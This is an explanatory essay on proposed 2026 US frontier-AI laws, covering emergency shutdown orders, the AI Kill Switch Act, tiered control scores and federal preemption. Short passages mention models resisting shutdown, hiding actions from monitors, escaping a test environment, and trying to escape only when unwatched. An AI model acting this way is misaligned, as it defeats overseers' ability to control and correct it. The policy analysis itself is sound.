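A law with a sunset clause expires on a set date unless the legislature renews it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would end its whole system of federal regulation after nine years unless Congress voted to continue it. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would first review how well each part had worked.

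Expiry dates can also endanger laws that people still want. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 lets companies share cyber threat information without antitrust liability. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), political objections to the government's cybersecurity agency helped hold up a long-term renewal. A frontier AI law could lapse over a similar dispute just as models became more dangerous. Expiry dates are therefore better suited to experimental or burdensome duties than to basic ones such as incident reporting.

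ARI's plan would mostly prevent regulators from weakening protections before the expiry date. Regulators could add kinds of risk to the list but not remove any, and they could replace a technical requirement only if the public remained at least as safe. Companies could no longer weaken their commitments when a competitor did. But if one of the listed risks turned out to be negligible, developers would have to keep testing for it until Congress changed the law.

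### One trigger from finding to expiry

A trigger sets a duty in advance that will apply if a particular finding is made. For example, *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025), a proposal that builds on China's AI safety standards, suggests that developers announce beforehand how they will test for dangerous capabilities and which results would set off planned safeguards.

The FRONTIER Act's emergency powers work in a similar way, and the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office gives the deadlines. Suppose the bill becomes law, and a licensed auditor finds that a model can attack power grids and that users can easily bypass its safeguards.

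| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | Finding | The auditor determines that the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| By March 4 | Referral | The auditor must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours |
| March 8 | Temporary duty | After a preliminary determination, the Secretary orders the developer to suspend public access; the order lasts up to 45 days, until April 22 |
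| March 15 | Appeal | The developer requests an expedited hearing, at which the Secretary must justify the order; it can then go to a federal court in Washington |
| April 20 | Confirmation | The Secretary makes a full written finding and issues a final order, which lasts up to 90 days, until July 19 |
| June 1 | Early end | The developer's new safeguards meet the conditions in the order, so the Secretary must lift it |

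Even without new safeguards, the order would expire on July 19 unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem before the March order, but the Secretary could skip this step if the danger were too urgent.

Confirmation matters because a single alarming test is often wrong. In the earlier illustration, a test flagged 40 dangerous models and 95 harmless ones, so a flagged model had about a 30% chance of being dangerous. Suppose officials test those 135 models again with the same accuracy, and errors in the two tests are independent. The second test flags 32 of the dangerous models and about 10 of the harmless ones, so a model flagged twice has about a 77% chance of being dangerous. However, eight dangerous models pass the second test. A short order after one alarming test and a longer one after two is a reasonable compromise,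 particularly if the second team uses different methods and is less likely to repeat the first team's mistakes.

The bill's trigger is looser than its name, "imminent catastrophic risk", suggests. The bill defines this as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of certain very large harms. The risk must therefore be present or near, but the harm could be years away. A Secretary could argue that many frontier models meet this definition all the time.

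*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on LessWrong, makes nearly the opposite complaint, that the emergency powers apply only to risks of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or comparable damage, while lesser escapes by a model only have to be reported. Both criticisms have merit, because the trigger requires a very large possible harm but sets no threshold for how likely or how soon that harm must be. Congress could add thresholds for likelihood and timing.

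### Three designs for emergency orders

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give similar powers to the Department of Homeland Security. Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model, cut off users and shut it down completely. The department could also require them to prepare milder measures, such as slowing the model or switching to an earlier version. It would have to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure.

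| | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act | ARI's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who issues the order | Secretary of Commerce | Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence | Senior officials named in the law |
| Finding required | Imminent catastrophic risk | A covered incident has occurred | Present or imminent severe harm |
| Expiry | 45 days, then 90 days for a final order | None in the bill | 72 hours, unless the government asks a court to extend it |
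| Challenge | Expedited hearing, then the courts | Petition within 48 hours; court review if requested within 60 days | A court must approve any lasting order |
| Maximum penalty for disobeying | $10 million per violation per day, with criminal liability if wilful | $20 million per day | Not specified |

The Kill Switch Act gives companies the weakest protection. The department has five days to answer a petition, and if it fails to answer, the order stands. An official could therefore keep a model off the market indefinitely without replying to the company's arguments, unless a court intervened. ARI's plan puts the burden on the government instead, but gives it 72 hours, which is very little time to prepare a case about a complicated model. The FRONTIER Act's 45 days are more realistic, if the hearing happens early in that period.

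The Kill Switch Act's definition of an incident also has a gap. It covers models that resist shutdown, hide their actions from monitors or pursue unintended goals, but excludes anything that happens during red teaming or other structured testing. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the break-in at Hugging Face, which began in a test. The bill's text is dated July 13, before OpenAI disclosed that incident. A regulator could argue that the test ended when the models left their controlled environment, but Congress should settle the point in the bill.

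Lieu said in August that the Kill Switch Act as written would not affect open-weight models, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

The FRONTIER Act would limit the government as well as developers. Its procedure would be the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The procedure would have given Anthropic reasons, a deadline and a hearing when the Commerce Department blocked Fable 5. But the limit applies only when an official cites that kind of risk, so the department might still use export controls by citing foreign military intelligence instead.

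### Early warning borrowed from banking

Emergency orders begin only after someone has found a grave danger. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes a system that would tighten controls earlier and more gradually. The system adapts Basel III, the international banking rules that require banks with riskier assets to hold more capital. It would apply to models that developers use internally, often before release.

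Under Mehta's plan, developers and outside testers would send reports to a government clearinghouse, which would pass them to specialists in each kind of danger. The clearinghouse could notice patterns across the industry, such as the same trick defeating safeguards at two companies. Three scores would determine how strictly each company had to control its model.

The first score, Effective Compute-at-Risk (ECAR), estimates how much damage a misaligned model could do:

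**ECAR = C × A × R**

Here *C* is training compute, *A* is the model's autonomy and *R* is its reach into other systems. *A* and *R* run from 0 to 1, where 1 is the highest level in the industry. Mehta's imaginary Model X has *C* = 3 × 10^26 FLOP, *A* = 0.70 and *R* = 0.15, for a score of 3.15 × 10^25. But the company has disclosed little about the model's tools, so *A* could be as high as 0.85 and *R* as high as 0.25. The regulator uses these upper values and gets about 6.4 × 10^25, which puts Model X in the strictest tier. A company can therefore lower its score by disclosing more.

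The second score counts hours of adversarial testing but gives less weight to hours from testers who lack independence or access. Model X's developer tested it for 1,200 hours, which count as 360 because the testers were not independent. A government institute tested it for 80 hours, which count as 32 because it had limited access. Contractors added 196 weighted hours, bringing the total to 588. The third score measures how consistently the model behaves safely under pressure.

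| Score | Model X | Illustrative standard for the strictest tier |
|---|---|---|
| ECAR | 6.4 × 10^25 | Tier begins at 5 × 10^25 |
| Weighted testing hours | 588 | At least 1,000 |
| Alignment robustness | 0.62 | At least 0.75 |

Model X falls short on both testing and robustness. It therefore can no longer write to the company's software pipeline, and the company cannot give it more users or tools until an independent evaluation is complete. These restrictions are much less disruptive than a shutdown, so it is reasonable to impose them based on weaker evidence than the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders require.

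Under Mehta's system, controls would generally follow recent trends, but a dangerous test result could tighten them immediately. They would relax when progress slowed, which Mehta thinks would help the system survive changes of government. ARI takes the opposite, one-way approach. But Mehta's system would start as a voluntary pilot, so no agency could enforce the restrictions on Model X. Mehta also worries that officials could use the reports to spy on companies or punish those out of political favour. To prevent this, Mehta proposes judicial review, expiry dates and limits on how the data is used.

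Scoring autonomy relative to the industry's most autonomous system can move a model to a less strict tier even though it could do as much damage as before. If a new system were twice as autonomous as the old leader, Model X's upper value for *A* would fall from 0.85 to 0.425. Its ECAR would drop to about 3.2 × 10^25, and it would leave the strictest tier. A regulator could avoid this by keeping an absolute minimum standard alongside the relative one.

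### Perplexity and the choice of a measure

Every trigger needs a measure, and once a duty depends on that measure, companies have a reason to game it. *Perplexity*, a standard measure of language models, illustrates the problem.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage one word (or piece of a word) at a time and gives a probability to each possible next word. If *p₁* to *pₙ* are the probabilities it gave to the *n* words that actually came next, then

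**Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)**

Suppose a model gave three words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a regulator might require stronger safeguards for any model whose perplexity falls below a set limit.

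Perplexity is useful because it takes little computation to measure and can keep falling after models have solved every task in a benchmark. In 2020, Jared Kaplan, later a co-founder of Anthropic, and colleagues showed that errors in predicting text fall predictably as developers use more compute and data. A company can therefore estimate a model's perplexity before training it, and California wants any coverage test to allow such an estimate.

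But perplexity misses much of what makes models capable. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks, can make it much better at programming or hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A limit on perplexity could therefore push companies to rely more on reinforcement learning.

Comparing models with people is difficult too. Shlegeris and colleagues found in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022) that even fairly small models of the time beat humans at predicting the next token. Those models were far worse than people at research and most other skilled work, so passing human perplexity is a poor indicator of when a model becomes dangerous.

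The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. With perplexity, for example, a company could make its model look less capable by mixing the model's predictions equally with random guesses. The three probabilities above would fall to about 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the perplexity would double to 8. But the model would still rank the possible words in the same order, so it could give the same answers by always choosing the most likely word. The unit also matters, since a perplexity of 4 per half-word is the same as 16 per whole word.

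A regulator could prevent these tricks by running the test itself on the original weights, with secret texts and a standard unit. It would still have trouble assessing a model that learned its dangerous skills through reinforcement learning. Perplexity may be a useful early sign that a new model needs closer testing, but it is a poor basis for deciding whether the model is safe to release.

Other measures have similar weaknesses. *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that a company under pressure to report fewer escapes could train a model not to try to escape, or end up with one that tries only when nobody is watching. The number of reports would fall in both cases. Banks have also lowered their capital requirements by choosing favourable assumptions for their own risk models. Basel responded by setting a minimum of 72.5% of the figure from a standard method. If a bank's model puts its weighted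 risks at $50 billion and the standard method gives $100 billion, the bank must count $72.5 billion. Mehta proposes a similar minimum for ECAR, with outside audits and publication of both figures. AI regulators would first need a standard method that they trusted.

### Federal bills in 2026

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4. It covered frontier AI as well as subjects such as education, employment and fraud. After criticism of the draft, they and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23 as a separate, narrower bill.

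| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the main duties | Revenue above $500 million in the previous year | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years |
| Outside judgement of whether safeguards are adequate | All large developers | Only those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years |
| State laws displaced | Laws that specifically regulate AI model development | Laws on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reporting |
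| Expiry of preemption | Three years | None listed in the official summary |

The details of the June draft come from an earlier *Section-by-Section Summary* by Rep. Lori Trahan's office. Unlike the revenue tests in state law, the new spending test would cover a developer that has raised and spent billions but sold little. A startup with no sales would still avoid the main duties.

The FRONTIER Act would also require developers to report more incidents than California does, including any loss of control over a frontier model, even if nobody died or was injured. The bill would therefore probably cover break-ins like those in 2026, which fell outside the state definitions.

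None of these proposals had become law as of the latest records. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026), a September copy of the congressional record, lists only the FRONTIER Act's introduction and its referral to the House committees on Energy and Commerce and on Science, Space and Technology, both on July 23. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the Kill Switch Act in July, and Lieu was still pressing for its passage in August.

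### One national standard or state experiments

Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. Supporters argue that a frontier model is the same product in every state, so developers should not have to satisfy fifty regulators. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, presents the FRONTIER Act as a way to avoid a "patchwork" of state rules. The federal government can also involve intelligence agencies and test models in classified settings, which no state can do. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that Trump administration officials and many companies favour preemption.

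Opponents of federal preemption fear that Congress would remove existing protection and then fail to update its own law. Brad Carson, ARI's president, called preemption a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum, according to Roll Call. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, also opposed it, calling it a "non-starter".

The June draft would have displaced much more state law than a national standard for catastrophic risk required. Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would displace a California law on disclosing training data and part of another on labelling AI-generated content. The FRONTIER Act is narrower and preserves general laws, protections for children and rules about how people use AI. In a statement on Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes AI auditing, praised the narrower preemption and called the bill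 "the strongest ai safety proposal to date".

The bill itself is good evidence for the value of state experiments. Its definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, and its rules on auditors' competence and financial interests are almost the same as those in Illinois. Congress would be adopting ideas that states developed while preventing the states from developing more. It would also be acting before anyone knows how well the Illinois audits will work, since they do not begin until 2028.

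Differing state laws place little burden on developers at present because the laws overlap so much. That burden could grow quickly if states began to require different tests or set different limits on risk. The case for preemption is stronger for technical standards than for disclosure, because a developer can send the same safety framework to three states but cannot build one model that satisfies contradictory safety standards.

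As a compromise, ARI proposes that following federal law would satisfy a state requirement only if the federal duty covered the same conduct and protected the public at least as well. States could still demand more. The compromise would avoid duplicate paperwork, but it would give developers less certainty than a single national standard, and courts would have to decide which of two duties was more protective.

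Timing could also leave a gap. The FRONTIER Act would give large developers up to a year after enactment to publish a framework and arrange their first audit. If preemption began immediately, neither state nor federal law might require a framework during that year. Congress could prevent this by keeping each state duty in force until the corresponding federal duty took effect. It could also restore the June draft's three-year limit, so that preemption would end unless Congress had seen enough evidence to renew it.
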